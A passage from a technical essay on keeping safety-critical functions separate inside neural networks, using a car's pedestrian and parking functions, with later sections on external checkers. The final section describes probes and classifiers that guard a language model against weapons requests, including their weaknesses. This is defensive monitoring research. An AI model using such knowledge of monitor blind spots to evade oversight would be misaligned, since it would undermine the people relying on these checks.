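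The developers then replaced the code expert with a better one. The code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and the safety score fell from 94.3 to 94.0. Because these scores are averages, the small drop in safety could still result from many new failures offset by fixes to old ones.

Such failures could arise because adding a new code expert can alter the attention and routing that the safety expert depends on, even though the safety expert's own weights stay the same. Freezing the shared layers, as in FlexOlmo, did not work for this kind of training. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with them frozen and 46.4 when training could also change the embeddings and the output layer. The mathematics and code experts needed changes to the attention layers too. When merging the experts, the developers average the different versions of these layers and then retrain the router.

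When three of the five experts ran on each token instead of all five, the mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 19.5, while the safety score stayed at 93.3. Either the router often left out the mathematics expert, or that expert needed help from others. In either case, the model could not rely on a single expert for mathematics.

### Keeping a document within a group of experts

EMO, the model with 128 experts, learns its own groups. For each training document, the router averages its weights over all the tokens and picks a pool of experts. It then sends every token in the document only to experts from that pool. The pool size varies at random between documents, so the model learns to work with groups of any size. Because documents usually stick to one subject, the experts come to specialise by subject without subject labels.

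To make this work, Wang, Bhagia and Min had to balance the load over a much larger set of documents. Balancing over only a few documents at a time pushes each document's tokens across many experts, but the pool requires them to keep to a few.

They then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject and deleted the others:

| Experts kept | Loss in EMO | Loss in a standard mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
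| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

Using all its experts, EMO performed about as well as the standard model, though it scored slightly lower on school mathematics (12.0 compared with 13.9). This is good evidence that training can make groups of experts nearly self-sufficient with little loss in performance. However, subjects were less distinct in the early layers, and the shared expert and the attention layers were used for every subject.

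In one further trial, the team took out a group of 32 experts, trained it separately and put it back. The whole model improved, but did not do as well as the group alone. The other experts, or the way the router mixed them in, were still affecting the result.

The method would also need another signal in a car, because it separates subjects that appear in different documents. If each camera image counted as a document, pedestrians and parking spaces would often appear in the same one, and the router would put both functions in the same pool.

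### Setting most of the weights to zero

A mixture of experts skips whole blocks of weights but keeps each block dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models in which almost every individual weight is zero. They start with a dense network and, after each training step, keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the number of weights they keep, and in the sparsest models about one in 1,000 remains.

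The models learned to continue computer code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing text with the right quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it while everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the network badly hurt performance on its task.

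The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between these parts and the rest of the network. The other 32 could carry interference into or out of the circuit. An engineer could examine them by hand, which would be impractical in a dense network.

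Gao and colleagues found run-time interference in a second circuit by reading the network, before any test had revealed it. To detect whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would make the model miss the nesting, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it misjudge the nesting. The long-list failure appeared in dense models of similar ability too.

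A small circuit is not necessarily isolated. If each neuron takes input from three others in the layer below, a neuron eight layers up can depend on as many as 3⁸ = 6,561 of them. Non-interference requires that no path lead from the parking side to the pedestrian score, and a network with very few connections per neuron can still contain such a path. The training method also lets a zero weight become nonzero again if it becomes one of the largest in its matrix, so an update can open a connection that an engineer had found closed.

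Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size also makes the model less capable. A larger model can recover some of that ability, but the team has not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can individually explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights, a far larger share than in dense models. It also notes that a single weight can take part in many circuits.

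A milder approach allows many connections but discourages those between groups of neurons. Golechha and colleagues tried this in 2025 by adding a penalty for such connections to the training loss. The groups learned smaller, distinct circuits that did not overlap. But this penalty only rewards separation between groups and does not specify which function belongs in which group.

### Why the router needs the highest level

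Routing can completely block one way for functions to affect each other. If no token in an image uses a certain expert in any layer, that expert's weights cannot affect the result for that image. Software could confirm this for each image by recording which experts ran. In an ordinary mixture of experts, though, few images would pass this check, because most experts process at least one patch. Zero weights also completely block influence between two functions if every path between them contains one. Otherwise, sparsity only reduces the number of connections to inspect.

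The guarantee about idle experts depends on the router. In the four-expert example, a wrong score sent the pedestrian input to the parking expert, and the car did not brake. Because a router error alone can violate the braking requirement, the router needs ASIL D under the coexistence rule, even if most of its tokens concern parking. Code that enforces a capacity limit would also need ASIL D. GRAM avoids this problem because it has no learned router.

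ASIL D is harder to achieve for a router than for a partitioning kernel. A kernel follows a schedule and an access table that engineers wrote and no application can edit. A router calculates its choices from the residual stream, which attention and all the earlier experts have written to, so a parking expert in layer 3 can change which expert processes the pedestrian in layer 4. Unless the developers can bound that influence, for instance with the margin m / ‖w_2 − w_1‖, the parking expert also needs ASIL D, and routing has not reduced how much of the network must meet the highest level.

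## Can separation be built into the network's structure?

A mixture of experts relies on a trained router to keep functions apart. Designers can instead fix the connections before training so that no path leads from the non-critical function to the critical one. Later training cannot create such a path, but the critical function is isolated only if the non-critical one can't affect it by some route other than the network's weights.

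### A stream that never reads the other

Divide the activations of every layer into a critical stream a_s and another stream a_q. In the running example, a_s serves pedestrian detection and a_q serves parking. Each layer computes

new a_s = f(W_ss · a_s + b_s)

new a_q = f(W_qs · a_s + W_qq · a_q + b_q)

where f treats each number separately, for example by replacing negative values with zero. As a single matrix, the weights form four blocks, one of which is zero:

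| | From the critical stream | From the other stream |
|---|---|---|
| To the critical stream | W_ss | 0 |
| To the other stream | W_qs | W_qq |

Parking may read the pedestrian stream, which the coexistence rule allows, but the pedestrian stream never reads parking.

The proof of non-interference compares two runs of the network that have the same critical input x_s but may differ in any way in the other input and the other stream's weights. Both runs start with the same a_s. Each layer computes the new a_s from only the old a_s, W_ss and b_s, so a_s is the same in both runs after every layer. A pedestrian head whose only input is a_s therefore gives the same score. This argument is unwinding applied to layers, and it holds for every image and any parking weights, including weights trained later.

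Both streams can use the camera image. The image is then part of x_s, and x_q contains only the inputs unique to the parking stream, such as ultrasonic sensor readings. The proof shows that those readings and the parking weights cannot change the pedestrian score, but it does not show that the score is correct.

Suppose a critical value of 1 has a weight of 2, so the next critical value is 2. A tiny stray weight from the other stream makes that value depend on parking:

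| Weight from the other stream | Other value is 5 | Other value is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 2.05 | 3 |

If the other value stays near 5 in every test, the stray weight looks harmless.

Designers should leave the zero block out of the calculation instead of storing zeros and multiplying by them. A parking value above about 65,504 can overflow to infinity in the common 16-bit format. In standard computer arithmetic, infinity times a stored zero gives an error value called "not a number", which would then enter the critical stream. A memory fault can also change a stored zero. If the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit zero flips, the zero becomes 2.

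### Interference without a connecting weight

The proof also fails if any step in the network mixes the streams, as the rescaling in transformers does. Suppose a layer divides a critical value s and another value q by their joint root mean square:

new s = s / √((s² + q²) / 2)

When the critical value s is 1 and the other stream's value q is 5, the divisor is √13, or about 3.6, and the critical value becomes 0.28. When q is 100, the critical value becomes 0.014. If the next weight is 2 and the car brakes when the result exceeds 0.5, it brakes in the first case, at 0.55, but not in the second, at 0.03. The other stream changes the braking decision even though every weight from it to the critical stream is zero. Designers can prevent this by rescaling each stream separately.

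Attention can have the same effect, as with the camera and LiDAR encoders. A parking patch with a high score reduces the weight on the pedestrian patch, even if the parking patch contributes nothing to the critical stream. To prevent this, the critical stream has to compute its own attention scores and exclude parking patches before the scores become weights.

Number formats can also link the streams. Many chips store activations as 8-bit integers to save memory and time. In one common scheme, the program divides the largest value in a layer by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every value to a whole number of steps. If both streams share a step size, a large parking value can erase a critical value of 1:

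| Largest parking value | Step size | Critical value in steps | Critical value after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.039 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 2.36 | 0 | 0 |

A separate step size for each stream removes this link.

Finally, both streams usually run on the same accelerator, a chip built for matrix multiplication. A broken multiplier can corrupt both streams, a common-cause failure that no arrangement of weights prevents. A fault in the addressing circuits could also write a parking result over a critical one. Engineers have to handle these faults with ordinary hardware measures, such as error-correcting memory and duplicate calculations.

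### Results that depend on the rest of the batch

Computers often process several inputs together in a batch, which makes better use of the chip. In an ordinary network, the other inputs in the batch can affect an input's result only because computers round after each addition, which makes the order of additions matter. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the computer adds from left to right, and 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Graphics chips split long sums into parts, and the number of parts often depends on the batch size, so changing the batch size can change the order of additions.

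A routine is batch-invariant if an input's result stays identical to the last bit whatever else is in the batch. This is non-interference between the inputs in a batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a routine for a language model's attention step. Under the routine's formula, the chip splits the sums for a long request into 64 parts if the request runs alone, but into 9 if seven similar requests run alongside it.

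Bao and colleagues examined 131 published routines that AI agents had written for graphics chips. Of the 83 that process batches of independent inputs, 19 were not batch-invariant, meaning that the result for an input could change with the batch it was in. Ordinary correctness tests miss this fault because they allow small rounding differences. The researchers built a tool that searches the code for settings that depend on batch size, then runs the same input in different batches and compares the outputs bit by bit. When AI agents used the tool while writing new routines, the share that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the routines kept about 92% of their average speed gain.

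A rounding difference can change one word in a language model's answer. The model processes the words it has already written before producing the next, so that change can alter the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identified changing load, and therefore changing batch size, as the main reason language model services give different answers to the same request.

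*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how large such differences can become by running models in 12 settings that varied in chip type, number of chips and batch size. The models always chose the most likely next token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises the results for a common 16-bit format. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models' answers diverged within about the first 100 tokens on almost every problem. Since the hardware varied too, other requests in the batch did not cause all of this variation.

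Testing a few batch sizes may not reveal that a request's output depends on its batch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that some changes in batch size left a request's output probabilities unchanged because the chip happened to add numbers in the same order. In a mixture of experts, the batch can also affect which experts run. *DiFR* (2025) names capacity limits as one cause.

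Developers can fix the order of additions, but this slows computation. *Accelerating the Mitigation* cites a slowdown of about 20% for matrix multiplication. *LLM-42* (2026) found a substantial slowdown in complete serving systems, and suggests that this may be why operators mostly use reproducible execution for debugging. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch to a repeatable size, so most of the fast routines can stay in use.

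A car's developers can solve this problem more easily, because they know in advance which cameras the car has. If pedestrian detection always runs as its own batch of fixed size, parking images cannot change the order in which its numbers are added. The problem returns if images from the parking cameras join that batch when the car is moving slowly. The pedestrian score would then usually change only slightly, but even a slight change matters if the score is very close to the braking threshold.

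### Keeping the critical weights out of later training

The zero block protects the critical stream at run time but not during training. The parking stream reads a_s through W_qs, so gradients from parking errors flow back through the same connection and change W_ss. Developers can block the gradient there, or train the critical stream first and freeze it. Researchers in continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones, have developed several ways to freeze or reserve weights.

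Progressive networks, which Andrei Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, closely resemble the two-stream design. Developers train one column of layers for the first task and freeze it. Each later task gets a new column that can read all the earlier ones, but no earlier column reads a later one, so the old outputs stay the same. The drawback is that the network grows quickly as tasks are added. If all columns are equally wide and each reads every earlier one in full, K tasks need K(K + 1)/2 times as many weights as one task, which is 3 times as many for two tasks and 55 times as many for ten.

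PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik published in 2018, keeps the network the same size. Developers train the network on the first task, set the smallest weights to zero, briefly retrain the others and freeze them. They then train the zeroed weights on the next task. Each task leaves fewer weights for the next. If each keeps half of the weights available to it, the first gets 50% of the network's weights, the second 25% and the third 12.5%.

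To run an old task in PackNet, the program has to switch off all the weights added since. Suppose the pedestrian function has a frozen weight of 2 and leaves the weight from a parking value free, which training for parking later sets to 0.01. The critical value is 2 with the later weights off, but 2.05 or 3 with them on, depending on the parking value, as before. Because parking needs those weights on and the pedestrian function needs them off, the car has to run the network twice for each image, as with a parking module that switches on and off.

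Hard attention to the task, a method that Joan Serrà and colleagues published in 2018, reserves activations instead of weights. For each task, the network learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for every activation. Training pushes these values towards the two ends. When a new task trains, the program multiplies each weight's gradient by

1 − min(m_in, m_out)

Here m_in and m_out are the highest mask values that any earlier task gave to the activations at the weight's two ends. If both are 1, the weight cannot change. If either is 0, the weight can change freely, and the earlier tasks are unaffected as long as they run with their own masks. The guarantee is exact only if the masks are all 0 or 1. For example, if both values are 0.98, the weight still receives 2% of its gradient. This method also needs a separate run for each task.

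With exact masks, all three methods can meet the training-time condition for the critical weights if developers train the critical function first and also freeze everything else it uses, including the recorded averages in batch normalisation. If parking came first, the pedestrian function would use features shaped by parking data.

Training in this order also means that the pedestrian function gains nothing from parking images, although parking can reuse the pedestrian features. Strict freezing would therefore give up any benefit of joint training for the critical function, such as the small gain for vehicle detection in FisheyeMultiNet. When the developers later retrain pedestrian detection, they will change the features that parking uses, so they will have to test parking again and perhaps retrain it.

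### Proving a limit for a nearly separate network

If exact zeros cost too much accuracy, developers might accept small weights from the other stream. They would then need a limit ε on how far that stream can move the critical output:

|F(x_s, x_q) − F(x_s, x_q′)| ≤ ε

for every critical input and every pair of other inputs in the permitted range. With ε = 0, this is run-time non-interference for a fixed set of weights.

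A simple estimate can give a limit that is too large to be useful. Suppose that in each layer the other stream can add 0.01 to a critical value, and that the layer can also double any existing difference. The difference could then reach 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two, and 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, after ten. The real difference may be far smaller, but proving this takes a more precise calculation.

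The calculation has to compare two runs because, as *Hypercontracts* (2021) explains, a single run can never disprove non-interference. In the invented network, a pedestrian score of 0.4 shows that parking interfered only when compared with a run in which the same pedestrian gets 0.7 with a different parking input.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) turns this comparison into a question that existing verification tools can answer. The engineer makes two copies of the network, gives both the same critical input and lets the other inputs differ. The tool then checks whether the outputs can differ. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard language for such questions, in which one query can use the same network several times. Users of the previous version had to merge the copies into one larger model. With the merged model, tools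 could not share limits between the copies, and the file they verified was not the one in the product.

Tools get much better limits if they track the difference between the copies directly. In the invented network, p = u − 0.3v, with u and v between 0 and 1. If a tool bounds each copy separately, p lies between −0.3 and 1 in both, so the difference could be as large as 1.3. But the copies have the same u, which cancels:

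p − p′ = −0.3 · (v − v′)

The difference is therefore at most 0.3.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to networks with many layers. It describes the possible activations as a zonotope, which is a centre point plus a set of directions, each with a limited range of movement. The paper's tool, TwoSafe, calculates one zonotope for each of the two runs and a third for the difference between them. Multiplying by weights keeps a zonotope exact. When a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, the tool cannot represent the neuron exactly, so it adds a direction to cover the possible error. These errors can accumulate. In the paper's small example network, the calculated output range is 0 to 3, while the true range is 0 to 2.

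TwoSafe checks whether a slight change to any input in a large region can alter a confident classification. An earlier method had handled networks with up to 15 neurons. TwoSafe verified one with 500 neurons and 561 inputs, and another with six layers of 50 neurons. For the six-layer network, the proof took about three minutes for classifications with at least 99% confidence and almost two hours for those with at least 70%. At 60%, the tool reached its two-hour limit.

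Larger input changes were also harder to verify. On the 500-neuron network, TwoSafe proved the property at every confidence level tested for changes of 0.001, but only at the 99% level for changes of 0.01. A non-interference proof would have to let the parking inputs vary over their whole range. Very small weights between the streams would help, because they keep the difference in the critical stream small.

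Wurm proved that checking exact non-interference is co-NP-complete for networks whose neurons replace negative values with zero. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size, though many individual cases may still be easy. Wurm also argues that the exact property is the wrong requirement for an ordinary trained network, which will usually fail it by a margin too small to matter. Developers would normally want a limit on how much interference occurs.

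A limit proven for one set of parking weights no longer holds when the parking team changes them. To cover all future weights, a tool would have to treat the weights as unknown too, and Wurm shows that this makes verification even harder. This is true even in networks with no non-linear step, because unknown weights multiply unknown activations. Memory faults pose the same problem because they also change weights. An exact zero block avoids this problem because the proof never uses the parking weights.

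A range check between the streams, like the limit on v in the invented network, can also avoid it. The engineer can then leave the parking stream out of the calculation and treat the values that cross into the critical stream as unknown inputs within the permitted range. The resulting limit holds for any parking weights, as long as the range check works.

### What verification tools can handle

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, considered it unlikely that traditional verification methods would scale to networks with millions of neurons. Tools have since done so for some properties. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties in the test on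 VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and more than 13 million neurons.

Each of those properties concerned limited changes to one photograph. Some allowed a single pixel to change, and others allowed all 150,528 input values to change. A non-interference proof would have to cover every image and compare two runs of the network. TwoSafe's networks, with a few hundred neurons, are a better guide to what tools can prove for a whole input region.

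The competition also included a reduced version of YOLO, an object detector, which took images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The tools had to prove that at least one box would still identify the same object after a small change to the image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. Another group of tasks compared two inputs and included checks that a network's output never falls when an input rises. The winner proved all 194 of them.

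Transformers remain harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition had only 68,000 and 76,000 weights. They also used batch normalisation, whose scale is fixed after training, instead of the usual rescaling step. This removes one of the hidden channels that a non-interference proof for a real transformer would have to cover. The winner proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 but gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition.

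*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculated limits on the output of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, under tiny changes to its internal input. The researchers widened these limits by a safety factor chosen through tests. A factor of 1.5 left some limits too narrow. A factor of 2 removed all the errors they had found, but at one size of change it reduced the share of verified cases from 54% to 40%. Because the factor came from tests, the limits are not proven to hold for untested cases.

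Engineers also have to trust the tool. Even the competition's winner gave one wrong answer in the main track, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect or unsupported answers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Roy and colleagues point out that tools often calculate with exact real numbers, whereas the product rounds. A small verified limit would need an allowance for rounding, and a proof about real numbers would also not cover the case where zero times infinity gives an error.

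### When is it still one model?

If the parking stream doesn't read the critical stream either, W_qs is also zero, and the network is two networks stored in one file. Ladner and colleagues describe a test that packages networks this way. The networks consist of several separate calculation paths, but many verification tools accept only ordinary layered networks, so the designer stacked the paths into wide layers with many zero weights. Stacking doesn't change the calculation, so whether the paths count as one network depends on how they are stored.

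The one-way design still shares something. For a layer with 1,000 activations on each side, divided equally between the streams, the numbers of weights are:

| Design | Weights | What the functions can share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense layer | 1,000,000 | Each can use the other's features |
| One-way streams | 750,000 | Parking can use pedestrian features |
| Separate streams | 500,000 | Nothing |

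In the one-way network, however, the critical stream is effectively a separate model. Engineers could delete the parking stream without changing the pedestrian score for any image, so the critical stream has to be a complete pedestrian detector with enough capacity of its own.

This lets engineers use ordinary partitioning again. They can run the pedestrian stream first, in its own partition, and copy its activations to a buffer that the parking partition can only read. Memory protection and time slots then keep faults in the parking program from affecting the pedestrian stream. The pedestrian stream, its training data and the code that fills the buffer still need to meet ASIL D, but the parking stream can stay at QM.

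How much computation this saves depends on how useful the pedestrian features are for parking. If a small parking head can use them, the result is close to Tesla's frozen backbone, and the car avoids most of the computation of a second network. If parking needs a full stream of its own, the car has to run the equivalent of two networks, and putting them in one file saves almost no computation.

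## Is it better to put the safety function outside the model?

Developers often add a separate program to check the model's results instead of separating functions inside the model. This pairs a complex function that does the work, called the doer, with a simpler checker that is developed and assessed separately. The checker can block the doer's commands or switch to a safe fallback. Undetected interference inside the doer is then acceptable as long as the checker catches the dangerous results.

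### Simplex, step by step

The classic version of this idea is the Simplex architecture. As Crenshaw (2008) recounts, Lui Sha described it in 2001 as a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. It is a form of run-time assurance, which means checking a system's behaviour while it operates. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe four parts:

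- The primary controller computes the command that suits the task best. It can be a neural network or a human pilot.
- The backup controller computes a simple safe response, such as full braking.
- The monitor predicts whether the primary command would take the machine out of its safe states.
- The decision logic passes on one of the two commands.

A state counts as safe only if the backup can still prevent the accident from there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. If full braking slows a car by b metres per second every second, a car at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The safe states are therefore those in which the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

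d ≥ v² / (2b)

Suppose b is 5, the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and a faulty network keeps asking the car to accelerate by 2 metres per second every second:

| | Distance to obstacle | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 12.00 m | 10.0 m/s | 10.00 m |
| After one step of acceleration | 10.99 m | 10.2 m/s | 10.40 m |
| After a second step | 9.96 m | 10.4 m/s | 10.82 m |

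The monitor allows the first step because the car could still stop afterwards. It rejects the second step, so the backup applies the brakes and the car stops with about 0.6 metres to spare.

The proof that this works is short. The car starts in a safe state, and the logic accepts a primary command only if the next state is also safe. Otherwise the car brakes, and braking from a safe state always leads to another safe state. The car therefore never leaves the safe states, whatever the primary controller does. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so developers can retrain the network without repeating it. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller, and they advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, since the extra parts cost money and can fail.

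When engineers cannot write the safe states as a formula, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill or, for an aircraft, in a holding circle. If the backup later fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the machine can follow the last one that passed the check. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) uses run-time checks so that engineers do not have to verify the backup in advance.

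Other designs adjust the primary command as little as possible instead of switching. This makes control smoother but requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares the main approaches and favours Simplex for systems with little computing power and tight deadlines.

### A jet that pulls up by itself

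F-16 fighter jets have carried a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since autumn 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

It has only this one manoeuvre. The computer predicts the path the manoeuvre would follow, compares it with stored terrain heights, and takes over when the path comes too close to the ground.

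According to Hobbs and colleagues, preventing collisions was the third priority in the design, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The system must not activate during landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. To find out when a takeover feels justified, researchers had pilots fly at the ground and pull up once they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers then classed a takeover as a nuisance if the jet could have waited more than 1.5 seconds and still escaped. One pilot said a single false takeover would probably make pilots switch the system off.

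Some driving systems now put safety functions outside the learned model. According to NVIDIA, its software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end network for the core driving and a parallel classical system for redundancy and safety guardrails. Waymo also uses a separate onboard validation layer to check a learned model's output.

### How the pair divides the ASIL

For emergency braking, the split D(D) + QM(D) would put the checker at D and leave the network at QM. This is attractive because the network is the hardest part to assess, but the checker then has to find the pedestrian and brake in time without the network's help. A checker that takes the pedestrian's position from the network does not qualify, because if the network misses the pedestrian, the checker does too.

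Where the checker runs also matters. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) catalogues doer and checker arrangements for IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, which has four safety integrity levels (SIL). A checker on the same processor core as the doer can catch design errors in the doer, but a fault in that core may disable both. For SIL 3 and 4, the two highest levels, one arrangement combines a doer built to a SIL up to two levels lower with two checkers that monitor the doer and each other. All three run on separate hardware, and the checkers use different types of processor. This arrangement still does not protect against a design error repeated in every version of the software.

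Most of the doer and checker pairs in the catalogue don't keep the function running after a fault. A parking aid can switch off, but a car on a motorway still needs steering. Its fallback has to drive the car to a safe stop, and the more driving it does, the harder it is to keep simple.

### What current guidance recommends

The National Academies expect that learned perception "will never be perfect" and want the rest of the system to allow for its errors. They recommend giving each learned component a novelty detector that raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. Another detector should check whether the car is still in the conditions it was designed for. The response can be milder than a veto. For example, if the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and try again from closer up.

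These detectors also make mistakes. A network learns only the distinctions that its training task requires, so a new kind of object can produce the same activations as a familiar one. Developers can test a detector on examples of new objects they have collected, but they cannot check before release whether those resemble the ones the car will encounter. The National Academies also want a separate team to verify the system with data that the team has collected itself.

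The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied the question with Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write that any performance guarantee requires the inputs to fit the distribution identified during development. They therefore include run-time monitoring in the safety assessment, along with the division of assurance levels between the network and other components. Their report is not binding. Uncrewed aircraft already have a standard for run-time assurance, ASTM F3269. Its first edition follows Simplex, and the second allows other kinds of filter.

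*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) combines ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the newer ISO/PAS 8800 into one development process for cars. This process too includes run-time monitoring and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. It requires the safety assumptions to be reassessed after every model update, whereas Hobbs and colleagues see no need to verify the checker again when the primary controller changes. Both can be right, since the proof for the braking rule still holds after an update, while the new network may trigger the brakes more often and a novelty detector tuned to the old activations may stop working.

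### What a simple checker cannot see

The F-16 system has an easy perception problem, because the terrain is in a stored map and instruments measure the jet's position. The braking rule relies on the car's perception for d. If perception misses a pedestrian, d becomes the distance to the next obstacle it detects, and the monitor approves every command until the car hits the person. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that d is correct.

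A checker with its own LiDAR could brake for any solid object in the lane without recognising it. That would protect someone already standing there, but it would not predict that a child on the kerb is about to run out, and it might stop the car for a drifting plastic bag. To do better, the checker needs a learned model of its own. If that model uses the same camera or similar training images, it will tend to miss the same people as the main model, and even a small proportion of failures that both share removes most of the benefit of a separate checker.

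False alarms limit how cautious a checker can be. Suppose it examines ten images per second and raises one false alarm per million images. The car then brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. If a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours, there are about 36 false stops for each real one, and any of them could cause a rear-end collision. Engineers could require the alarm to persist for another five images, but a car at 50 km/h would travel about 7 metres in that half second before braking. Hobbs and colleagues contrast collision avoidance with lift doors, where a false alarm does little harm because people can take the stairs.

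### A separate classifier or a probe?

No formula like the braking rule can define a harmful answer from a language model, so the checker has to be learned. It can be a separate classifier that reads the conversation, or a probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the two at Anthropic as safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The name refers to the constitution, the written rules from which Anthropic generates the training examples.

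For each token, their probe computes

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from all layers, w and b are trained numbers, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The guarded model has already computed a, so the probe adds almost no work. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The team averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't block an answer.

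Cunningham and colleagues set each checker to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, then measured how much harmful content it missed. The probe beat the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost matched the larger, which was about three times the size, but it flagged harmless science questions more often. The probe and the larger classifier together missed less than either did alone, and less than the two separate classifiers together. Their scores were also less correlated than those of the two separate classifiers, so the probe adds information. However, these comparisons between checkers don't measure how often the probe fails when the guarded model fails, which is what matters for independence.

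The final design uses both. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores settles the result. These are the costs and refusal rates of the four systems:

| System | Computation, relative to the first system | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
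| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last system uses about an eighth as much computation as the third but refuses slightly more. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges to a second check, and 5 ended in a refusal. Most of the probe's false alarms therefore only added some computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such cascades to a 2001 object detector whose first stage used little computation to discard most candidates. A car could use a cascade too, provided the second check finishes before the car has to brake.

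### Inside information and its price

In the invented network, a probe that raises an alarm whenever the free-space signal v exceeds 1 would do so beside the huge empty lot, before a pedestrian steps out. A separate checker that receives only the camera image cannot measure v.

When retraining doubles v on every image, the same probe raises false alarms on ordinary streets where v was previously above 0.5. It also can't detect the pedestrian in the rain cape if the backbone's activations are the same as for an empty road. A separate network with its own backbone might still detect that person.

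Anthropic's probe worked best when it read every layer, so a change anywhere in the model can alter the probe's inputs. Developers have to recheck the probe after each model update and may have to retrain it. A separate classifier reads only text, so developers can keep it when they replace the model, though they should still test it on the new model's answers.

A probe also cannot meet the ASIL requirement in place of the model it reads. The probe sends nothing back, so it cannot interfere with the model, but the model can interfere with the probe. Under the coexistence rule, every layer that an ASIL D probe reads would also have to meet ASIL D. A separate learned checker could in principle be the D(D) half of a decomposition if it had its own sensors, hardware and training data. The developers would still have to justify a trained network at ASIL D, though perhaps a smaller one with only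 one function.

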